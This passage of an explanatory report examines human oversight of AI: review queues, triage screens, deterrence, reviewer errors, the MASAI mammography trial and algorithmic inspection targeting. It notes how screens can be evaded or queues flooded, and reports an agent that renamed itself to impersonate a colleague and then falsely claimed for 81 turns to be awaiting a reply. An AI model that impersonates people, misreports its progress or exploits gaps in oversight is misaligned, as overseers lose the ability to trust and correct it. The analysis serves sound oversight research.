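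A screen could catch every planted case and still miss a private code like the one the Ash user invented, or a fraudster who has learned to avoid the words that trigger the screen. The company also can't learn the base rate from planted cases. It might find that a screen catches 95% of a certain kind of fraud without knowing whether there were ten real attempts that day or ten thousand.

### Backlogs

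Reviewers can also have enough time on average and still fall behind, because flags arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest model of a queue, an average of *a* flags arrive per day at random times, and a single team can review *c* per day. If *a* is smaller than *c*, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(*c* − *a*) days.

With a capacity of 100 and 80 arrivals a day, the formula gives a twentieth of a day, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift. With 99 arrivals, it gives a full working day. With 101, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing, by about one item a day in the long run. After 250 working days, the backlog would be at least 250 items, or two and a half days of work. The delay is small at first, but it grows for as long as arrivals exceed capacity.

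*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) finds the same pattern when several people share the work. The chance of having to wait stays modest until staff are busy about 80% of the time, then rises steeply. The paper compares teams of 6, 10 and 15. Larger teams do better at any given level of use, but the chance of waiting still rises steeply for all of them near full capacity. An oversight office that keeps every reviewer fully occupied should therefore expect a backlog.

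Items that come back for another review add to the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) models work in which some AI-assisted tasks fail and return to the queue for correction. In oversight, the returning items might be appeals from users whose accounts a reviewer closed. If one review in ten leads to another, 90 new items a day become 100 reviews a day, and a team that can do 100 has no spare capacity.

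Planners can badly underestimate this effect. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studied a phone line for American food aid, where callers who give up tend to call again. A standard staffing formula assumes they never call back, and in the worst case it prescribed 84% fewer staff than a model that counted the repeat calls.

A long queue matters most when an AI agent is waiting for permission to act, or has already acted and the effects will soon be irreversible. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, requires a time limit for each type of escalation, based on how long the action can still be undone. If no reviewer answers in time, the system refuses the action. This protects against harm from slow reviews, but it also blocks harmless work when reviewers are busy.

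Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, ask instead how the threshold for human review should respond to a backlog. Each item added to the queue delays those behind it, so a review causes more delay when the queue is long. In their model, the best policy raises the threshold as the backlog grows, so people review fewer of the moderately risky items. When the software becomes less reliable, the policy lowers the threshold, which sends more items to review and lengthens the queue. If the arrival rate and the software's error rate are together too high, no policy can keep errors acceptable without the queue growing endlessly.

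This policy minimises total cost, with delay and harm both measured in money. A safety regulator might not accept trading harm against delay. An attacker who could fill the queue with harmless flags might also be able to raise the threshold when it suited them.

Escalating every action to human reviewers can let more dangerous actions through than escalating only some. Turan (2026) found this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by simulating reviewers who become less reliable as their workload grows. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and used a small set of actions, so the simulation doesn't establish how many escalations are too many.

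### When review becomes nominal

An overloaded office often avoids a visible backlog by spending less time on each case. Hiroki Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) builds a general argument on this, which *Flow-by-Flow* develops. If V items arrive in a period and each takes L hours to review properly, people can do so for all of them only if V × L is no larger than C, the hours available. Once the workload stays above that limit, some items get no review or all of them get a worse one. Outsiders may not notice that review has become nominal, because the office still issues approvals at the usual rate.

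Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, names three conditions under which this state lasts:

- People or organisations, and not the AI, answer for the errors that come to light.
- Review capacity is limited and grows slowly.
- Anyone can submit material, and AI makes it cheap to submit more.

The argument also applies only to fields where errors can do severe harm and no mechanical test can establish that an output is correct. Naito's main examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The argument doesn't cover a hospital that uses AI to help with diagnoses, because the number of patients limits the number of cases.

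Some evidence supports both halves of the argument. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents of doubtful validity after promotions reduced their time per application. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A later version of *The Supervision Paradox* adds data on about 25,000 preprints, showing that output accelerated in fields where all the work is done on computers and levelled off in fields that depend on physical experiments.

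Suppose an office has 20% more capacity than it needs, and its workload grows by 30% a year while its staff stays the same. It will be overloaded in about eight months. Doubling the staff postpones this by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by 11.4 years. A one-time improvement delays overload by a fixed time, however large the office, whereas slowing the workload's growth has a benefit that keeps increasing.

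Naito uses this result to argue for limits on the flow of material into review. But the same formula supports automated triage more strongly than he suggests. A screen that removes 99.9% of the human workload postpones overload by about 26 years at 30% annual growth, and by ten years if the workload doubles every year, which is still a long time for a regulator. Naito responds that someone has to check the screen as well, and that people remain responsible for what it misses. This is a fair point, since the number of misses grows with volume even if the review queue stays short. In the invented company, ten times as many exchanges would mean about 145 missed bad ones a day.

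Better AI does not automatically reduce harmful approvals either. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

Naito calls the limit on V × L an uncalibrated hypothesis. No one has measured when review in a particular office becomes nominal, and *The Supervision Paradox* concludes that the use of AI in high-stakes fields must shrink, which goes well beyond the arithmetic. For AI oversight, the conditions fit exchanges and agent runs much better than developers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists among the dangers of agents that work together that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and an official who supervises one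 of them does not face an open pool of submitters.

### Choosing what to review

When people can't review everything, they should start with the items where a minute of review prevents the most harm. To estimate this for each item, they can multiply the chance that it is bad by the harm it would do and by the chance that a review would prevent that harm, then divide by the minutes the review takes. If reviews always succeed, a 30-minute review of an item with a 1% chance of causing €1 million of damage prevents about €333 of expected damage per minute. A two-minute review of an item with a 50% chance of causing €1,000 of damage prevents €250 per minute. Reviewers should therefore start with the €1 million item, even though a ranking by probability alone would put it far below the other.

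The same reasoning shows when a review isn't worth doing at all. *Counting the Bandages* gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contain an error. In the paper's experiment, the AI checker, when told the true error rate, checked more as the rate rose, but not in the way this rule prescribes.

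In the invented company, a review takes six minutes. With one screen, reviewers have to read about 10,500 flags to find one bad exchange, which takes about 1,050 hours. Review is worthwhile only if a bad exchange does more harm than that time is worth. With two independent screens, finding one takes about 76 minutes. The harm from a stolen password might justify review with two screens but not with one, while the harm from help with a biological weapon would justify it in either case.

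Any such ranking has a weakness because the probabilities usually come from the screen itself. If the screen scores a dangerous type of exchange as harmless, the ranking puts it at the bottom, no one reads it and the mistake goes uncorrected. Reviewers therefore also have to read some low-ranked items.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payment errors in American food aid, comparing review of only the cases that an AI flagged with a mix that also included ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flagged cases alone and 27 with the mix. When it flagged only 60% of detectable errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The mix did better throughout and lost less when the AI got worse. The simulation assumed these detection rates. Payment errors are also far more common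 than the bad exchanges in the example, so ordinary reviews had a realistic chance of finding some.

### An algorithm for learning where the AI is wrong

In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) propose a method for deciding where such learning reviews should go. Their algorithm, TRD-UCB, divides a limited number of human judgements among many tasks for which an AI already supplies predictions. A task could be a survey question or a category of customer complaint. In AI oversight, it might be a type of deployment for which an official wants to know the share of bad answers.

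For each task q, the user supplies a weight w for how much accuracy matters and the cost c of one human judgement. The algorithm also needs the total budget, the AI's predictions and the range of possible answers. The user does not need to specify how reliable the AI is on each task, because the algorithm estimates this from a quantity A, the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. A is small if the AI's predictions closely track human answers or if those answers vary little.

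After n human judgements, the uncertainty about a task's average is A/n. One more judgement reduces it by about A/n². If A were known, the best plan would give each task a number of judgements proportional to the square root of wA/c. Since it isn't known, TRD-UCB proceeds as follows:

1. It collects a few human judgements on every task, at least two and in the tests three.
2. It estimates A for each task and adds a margin for uncertainty, which is large for tasks with few judgements.
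3. It calculates wA⁺/(cn²) for each task, where A⁺ is the estimate including the margin.
4. It requests the next human judgement for the task with the highest value, updates the estimates, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

If two tasks have equal weight and cost, ten judgements each, and known A values of 4 and 1, the calculation gives 0.04 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the next judgement goes to the first, which is the harder task. The margin in step 2 (the "upper confidence bound" in UCB) keeps the algorithm from neglecting a task that looked easy only because its first few judgements happened to agree.

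Ye and colleagues prove that the method's disadvantage, compared with a plan that knows every A in advance, shrinks in proportion to ln B/B², where B is the budget. The uncertainty shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/B, so with a large enough budget the disadvantage is negligible by comparison. The proof assumes that answers are bounded and that the AI predicts no task perfectly. It covers a theoretical version of the algorithm, while the experiments used a more practical version with a smaller margin.

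In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 judgements, TRD-UCB came within 3.4% of the ideal plan on the measure it tries to minimise, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. It needed up to 22.7% fewer judgements than the equal split to reach the same accuracy. The gains were much smaller on real data from a survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people, whose answers an AI had tried to predict. TRD-UCB saved at most 4.5% of judgements there, and the equal split was more accurate below about 1,650 judgements. The equal split also did better when the researchers adjusted the data so that all questions were about equally hard. An office with a small budget, or with no reason to think that the AI is much worse at some tasks than others, may as well divide its reviews equally.

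TRD-UCB also estimates averages rather than searching for rare disasters. For a yes-or-no question, variation is small when nearly all the answers are "no". Suppose that one category of deployment gives bad answers 10% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, and that the AI's predictions don't help with either. With equal weights and costs, the ideal plan gives the first category about 30 times as many reviews. The second category would need a weight about 900 times as large to get the same number of reviews.

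In the survey, when early answers to a yes-or-no question were nearly all the same, the algorithm treated the question as easy and stopped collecting answers too soon. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in the first few cases could also stop reviewing too soon. A wider margin reduced the problem in the survey, but a fixed minimum number of reviews or a set of planted cases seems safer for rare and severe harms.

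### Deterrence with incomplete checks

If the people being watched can choose whether to break a rule, officials don't need to check everything. Suppose a company would gain €1 million by skipping a required safety test and would face a fine of €15 million if caught. A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain. The chance must therefore be above one in fifteen, or about 6.7%. If the authority also takes back the gain, the threshold falls to one in sixteen.

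Fifteen million euros is also the fixed part of the maximum fine that the EU's AI Office can impose on developers, but the actual fine could be much lower. If the fine were €3 million, the chance of detection would have to be above one in three.

An inspection also detects a breach only if the inspector notices it. If inspectors notice half of the breaches at the companies they visit, they need to visit more than 13% of companies to reach a 6.7% chance of detection. When New York City checked hiring tools, its officials found one case of non-compliance where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. If all 17 were real, the officials noticed about 6%. At that rate, even inspecting every company in the city would not have reached the 6.7% needed to deter a breach at these stakes.

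Game theorists study this as an inspection game. If companies know that nobody will inspect them, they break the rule, and if they know that an inspector will come, they comply and the visit is wasted. Neither side does well by being predictable. When each responds to the other's behaviour, inspectors visit just often enough to make a breach unprofitable, and companies breach just often enough to make visits worthwhile. If a visit costs €20,000 and catching a breach is worth €400,000 to the public, the breach rate settles at 5%.

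In this model, a higher fine reduces the number of inspections but leaves the breach rate unchanged. An authority can do better if it publicly commits to a rate of random inspections above the threshold and keeps to it even when it finds nothing. To do so, it needs a budget that is not cut in years when inspections appear pointless.

Deterrence works differently against accidents, because a developer that doesn't know about a fault isn't weighing its profit against a fine. The threat of a fine may still persuade it to test more carefully, but only for problems it can imagine and has some chance of finding. *The Supervision Paradox* points out that a penalty also has no effect while errors go unnoticed, so overloading reviewers weakens deterrence as well as detection.

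An AI system has no money to lose, and fining its developer changes the system's behaviour only if the developer then changes the system. Developers can build a similar penalty into training by lowering the system's reward whenever it breaks a rule. *SARC* shows that the same threshold applies to this penalty. If an action earns a reward of G without a violation and a penalty of M with one, a system that maximises its reward will still choose the action whenever the chance of a violation is below G/(G + M). With the stakes in the example, that is again one in sixteen. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, so *SARC* uses software to block forbidden actions before the agent can carry them out.

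## Experiments on people who review what machines do

In experiments, reviewers miss many of the bad items that reach them, and they miss more when bad items are rare. The arithmetic of screening did not include these misses. Reviewers also tend to follow a machine's advice whether or not it is good. Most of the experiments used luggage scans, breast X-rays or job and loan applications, so applying the results to people who read AI conversations takes some guesswork.

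### Rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues simulated baggage screening in a laboratory and varied how often a bag contained the object people were looking for. Searchers missed 7% of the objects when half of the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers have missed 40% or more of rare targets in some experiments.

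Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old mammograms (breast X-rays), half of which showed a cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. They spread the 100 scans over nine months, so the share of all scans showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added scan. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them each read all 100 scans in a session of about three hours and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

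The comparison is imperfect because the six radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, since people should be more careful when they believe the patients are real.

Rarity seems to make people more reluctant to call a doubtful case positive. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy planted scans in the clinic and 27% in the later session, although that difference could be due to chance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause of misses, a habit of answering "no" so quickly that the search ends too early. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. The remedy depends on the cause, because a break may help someone whose mind wanders but won't make them readier to report a doubtful case.

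At still lower rates, people can miss most targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of an airport security game. Of the game's 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

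True cases may be much rarer among AI flags than among the images a radiologist reads. In the earlier example of a company with a billion exchanges a day, only about one flag in 10,500 from a single screen was correct. If reviewers miss 30% of the bad exchanges in that queue, which is optimistic for something so rare, they find 66 or 67 of the 95 that the screen flagged. A more precise screen can reduce reviewers' workload and also make them more accurate. Adding a second screen that makes independent mistakes leaves only 85 or 86 bad exchanges in the queue, but about one flag in 13 is now correct. If reviewers miss fewer than 22% of the bad exchanges in this shorter queue, they find more in total than they did with one screen.

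It may also leave them with harder cases, because the false flags that get past two screens are probably the ones that look most like real misuse. Reading a conversation from start to finish is also a different task from searching an image, so rarity may matter more or less for reviewing conversations than it does in a clinic.

### Automation bias

Reviewers learn to dismiss flags from a screening tool that is nearly always wrong and to accept recommendations from a system that is nearly always right. They get used to the common answer, so they miss the rare correct flag or wrong recommendation.

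Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research on how people work with algorithms in government and elsewhere. Green concludes that the vast majority of this research suggests people can't reliably protect against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight do harm when they assume it works, because they make governments feel safe adopting algorithms and make it easier for vendors and policymakers to avoid responsibility for the damage algorithms do.

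The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight protects people against discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI built to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating.

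Bias is hard to detect in a single case, because there may be a good reason for an AI to recommend a particular man over a particular woman. It becomes visible when someone compares the recommendations for hundreds of applicants, which a person who approves them one at a time doesn't do. New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias audit, which relies on that kind of comparison.

Switching to the fair AI reduced gender bias, which the human check had failed to do. It did not reduce bias by nationality, so some of that bias may have come from the participants. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the experiment as a reason to do more than have people check an AI's suggestions.

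The experiment concerned biased advice on individual applicants, so it doesn't show that people are equally bad at noticing an obvious blunder, such as a loan for a hundred times the amount requested. But software can catch that kind of error without a person.

### People who supervise language models and agents

People who oversee a language model often begin by trying to check everything. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw a model that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

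Other participants preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the model tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some focused on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. The workshops gathered experiences and design ideas but did not test which approach caught the most grading mistakes.

An agent leaves a longer record, and its mistake may come long before the failure is visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the analysis and no human reviewers took part, so the study shows what a careful reader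 could have found. People with a long queue of cases might well find less.

Outside this sample, Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Requiring a person to approve only outside changes, rather than every action, would have cut the approval requests from 98 to two, both for mistaken actions. The message would still have looked ordinary to anyone who didn't check the recipient.

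A high approval rate is only weak evidence of the careless approval that AI companies have warned about. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful user approves 98% of all requests, and a user who always clicks "yes" approves 100%. The difference is easy to overlook, even though the second user stops none of the harmful requests. A company could tell the two users apart by planting harmful requests in a test environment, much as Evans and colleagues planted cancers, and counting how many each user refuses.

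The time between a request and its approval would also help show whether the user read the request. A user who approves a 200-line command in one second hasn't read it, but a delay of a minute doesn't prove that the user did, because they may have been doing something else.

### A Swedish trial in which triage worked

AI sorted cases successfully in a large trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, as European guidelines recommend. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The AI also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more.

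The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
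| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms. The best evidence on what the screening missed is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and it met that standard.

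The higher share of cancers found may overstate the benefit of AI, because some cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue might never become dangerous. Radiologists found 68 of these non-invasive cancers with AI and 45 without it. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, however, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive ones.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows where the savings came from. The AI gave 7% of scans a score of 10, meaning high risk, and these contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found in the AI group. One in 14 of these scans showed a cancer. Among the 30,464 scans with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, or about one in 5,000 scans. At 50 scans an hour, the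 rate that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among these low-risk scans. Finding one among the high-risk scans would take about 33 minutes of work, even with two radiologists reading each scan.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the AI's score while reading, to make use of the rare-target effect. They expected radiologists to look harder when they knew that cancer was likely, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that it wasn't. Researchers worried mainly about automation bias might have hidden the score. The trial can't separate the benefit of showing the score from that of the sorting or the marks on suspicious spots, because the AI group had all three.

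### What MASAI had and AI oversight lacks

At least one person read every scan in the trial, even those with low scores. The AI decided whether a scan needed a second reader. AI companies rely much more on their screens, because people never see most of the exchanges that a screen passes as clean. The Swedish hospital could have avoided most of its remaining readings by skipping all scans with scores from 1 to 7, but it would have missed the six cancers that radiologists found in them. MASAI did not test whether skipping those scans would be safe.

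The researchers also learned the outcomes, because biopsies confirmed the cancers that screening found and two years of follow-up revealed many that it had missed. No one does comparable follow-up on chatbot users to learn which of them went on to commit fraud.

Cancer is also common enough to study. Screening found five or six cases per 1,000 women, so a trial of 106,000 women had hundreds of cancers to compare, whereas 106,000 exchanges from the invented company would most likely contain no bad ones.

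The cases in the trial stayed much the same throughout. The hospital used one kind of X-ray machine and one version of the AI, and the appearance of tumours didn't change. Lång and colleagues stored the scans to test later versions of the AI, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. AI developers change their models every few months, and people keep finding new uses for them.

Unlike a tumour, a person can also deliberately try to fool the software. A fraudster whose request is flagged can rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking parts or move to another service. A screen with a low miss rate in January may have a high one in June simply because people have had time to learn how to evade it.

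The trial has limits even as a guide to medicine. Sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced, read all the scans at one hospital, and only those with more than two years of experience could read scans alone. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once they have more evidence that it is safe.

Some AI oversight comes closer to these conditions. In Utah's pilot, an AI renews prescriptions, a narrow decision whose consequences doctors can often observe. A state could randomly assign renewals to different levels of review and compare the results for patients. The trial would have to allow for the occasional patient who lies to obtain a drug, and serious harm may be too rare to measure without a very large number of renewals. Even so, the state would learn far more from it than from counting the renewals that a physician approved.

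### The amount of review needed for a reliability target

MASAI measured what happened when radiologists did less reading. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead set a reliability target and calculated how much human review each AI system needed to reach it.

They gave 16 AI systems 750 medical cases each. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system searched the patient's record, chose one of four verdicts and stated how confident it was. If its confidence was below a threshold, the case counted as going to a clinician. Reliability was then:

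reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

The researchers used half of the cases to set each system's threshold and the other half to test it. A system passed only if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was above the target.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. An organisation that chose GPT-5.4 would therefore need about a third more reviewers than one that chose Sonnet 5.

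Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. By the formula, about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were correct, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well stated confidence separated good answers from bad ones, so a buyer can't tell from accuracy scores alone which system will need more staff.

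Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because it used only five levels of confidence, none of which worked as a threshold, so it reached the target only when people reviewed every case. With people reviewing only 10.9% of cases, GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, slightly above the target. It failed because, with 375 test cases, its true reliability could have been as low as 72.5%.

No clinicians reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, but the experiments on rare targets and automation bias cast doubt on figures like this. They report that Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would fail if they were right less than about 80% of the time. Reviewers' errors matter more for a system that relies on them more. More than one verdict in four was wrong in this test, so reviewers would at least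 have had many mistakes to find.

The assumption also explains the more alarming finding that, at a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. The researchers chose thresholds that exceeded the target by five percentage points as a safety margin, so the systems had to reach 90%. The assumed reviewers achieve exactly 90%, so a system could reach it only by sending them nearly everything. With better reviewers or a smaller margin, it would need less review. The comparison between systems at 76% is more informative than the jump in review at 85%.

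### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Reviewers may do poorly in experiments because their task is badly designed rather than because of a fixed human limit. Few people would do well with 15 seconds per case, no feedback and thousands of false alarms. Faas and colleagues take this view. Their participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reaches its decisions, a chance to contribute meaningfully and contact with other overseers. Others have suggested smaller queues, rotation between tasks and planted cases. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, with mixed results.

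Wolfe's group tested seven ways to help people find rare targets in laboratory searches, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. These included making people answer more slowly, having two people search together and adding other targets that appeared often. The only method that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

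Planted cases work in a similar way, because they make bad items less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that they reduced the problem. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people check each scan. The findings are compatible, because a second reader is a demanding standard, and planted cases may still be worthwhile for a company that can't afford one.

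Planted cases would be easy to produce but would soon outnumber the real ones. In the example with a single screen, 12,500 reviewers each check 80 flags a day. One planted case per reviewer per day would raise the share of bad exchanges in the queue to just over 1%. The queue would then contain 12,500 invented cases a day and 95 real ones, so the company would have planted about 99% of the misuse that reviewers found. The invented cases would have to be convincing, or reviewers would learn to spot them instead of real fraud. The company would also need a reliable way to remove them before anyone closed an account or called the police. Evans and colleagues had to create false names and medical records for their 100 scans and keep the scans out of the hospital's official results.

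Motivation seems to help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still affected them more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from motivation and from misleading people about their performance. An employer could use motivation more easily than false feedback, which would probably stop working once the staff found out.

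If reviewers miss cases mainly because their minds wander, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks should help. These changes wouldn't do much about reviewers' reluctance to report doubtful cases, which feedback or a different rule for when to escalate might reduce. An office could find out which problem it has by comparing how many planted cases reviewers miss early and late in a shift. If they miss as many in the first half hour as in the last, fatigue is probably not the cause.

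Showing reviewers the reasons for a flag may help them, depending on how good the reasons are. Older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms increased false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues note that its use in screening could not be justified. MASAI's newer software did not increase the rate of false alarms. The order in which radiologists saw the scans and marks may also have mattered. They first read each scan without the marks, so they had formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's. A company could do the same with AI conversations by letting reviewers read an exchange before showing them why the screen flagged it. This would take longer per flag, and nobody knows yet whether it would catch more misuse.

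## Public agencies that already sort their work by algorithm

Workplace inspectors, tax officials and police had more cases than they had time for long before anyone had to oversee AI. Many of their agencies now use software to choose which workplaces, tax returns or reports officials examine. Researchers can use the agencies' records to study how this sorting works over several years of ordinary use, which few experiments on reviewers allow. In some cases, researchers also knew what happened afterwards, so they could check whether the software had chosen well.

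### Workplace safety inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. In an earlier paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same researchers measured what those inspections achieve and whether a better choice of workplaces would achieve more. They could do so because one OSHA programme had made part of the choice by lottery:

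1. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries in the previous calendar year.
2. It put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list, and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list.
3. Each of its 81 area offices estimated how many inspections it could carry out. If an office couldn't cover its whole list, software drew the workplaces at random.

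The lottery was meant to ration inspections, but it also created two comparable groups, as in a medical trial. Johnson and colleagues compared 6,977 cases that the lottery selected between 2001 and 2010 with 9,164 that it passed over, counting each workplace once for every year it was on a list. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

That figure may be too high. The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance gave a reduction of only 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over four years, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". It also describes the estimate as conservative, because inspectors later visited about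 a quarter of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one.

OSHA's rule selected workplaces for inspection by their past injuries, and the data were old by the time an inspector arrived. The 2008 list used injuries from 2006. A warehouse with 50 full-time workers that normally has one serious injury a year, but had five in 2006, would have been on the primary list because of that one year.

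The researchers used machine learning to test two other rules. One selected the workplaces with the most predicted injuries at the time of the inspection. The other selected those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. An inspection may prevent more injuries at a moderately dangerous factory where managers fix every hazard found than at a very dangerous one where they ignore the inspector. To estimate the effect of an inspection, the software grouped similar workplaces and compared those that the lottery had selected with those it hadn't.

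With the same number of inspections, OSHA would have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had selected workplaces by preventable injuries instead of using its own rule. Selecting them by predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. Over the decade, up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured. The results were similar when the researchers trained their models only on data from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to later years, as OSHA would have had to do.

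However, this is a calculation from past records, and nobody has tried either rule in the field. ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025) reports that OSHA's May 2025 update to the programme still directed inspectors to the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates. An overseer of AI could copy the lottery more easily than the machine learning. If an office has 200 deployments on its list and time to inspect 50, drawing the 50 at random adds no work and lets the office find out later whether its inspections made a difference.

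### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Officials do not always follow the software's choices. In early 2016, Boston tried two algorithms that ranked restaurants by their likely hygiene violations. The city's 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only about 40% of them.

*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithms with the inspectors' own judgement. Every two weeks, each inspector ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they thought best. The simpler algorithm ranked them by the average number of violations at past inspections. The other also used data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, prices and opening hours. The city then gave inspectors a list that mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order.

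| Who ranked the restaurant highly | Average violation points per inspection | Share of these restaurants inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 8.2 | 61% |
| Simple algorithm | 12.2 | 32% |
| Algorithm with Yelp data | 12.7 | 31% |

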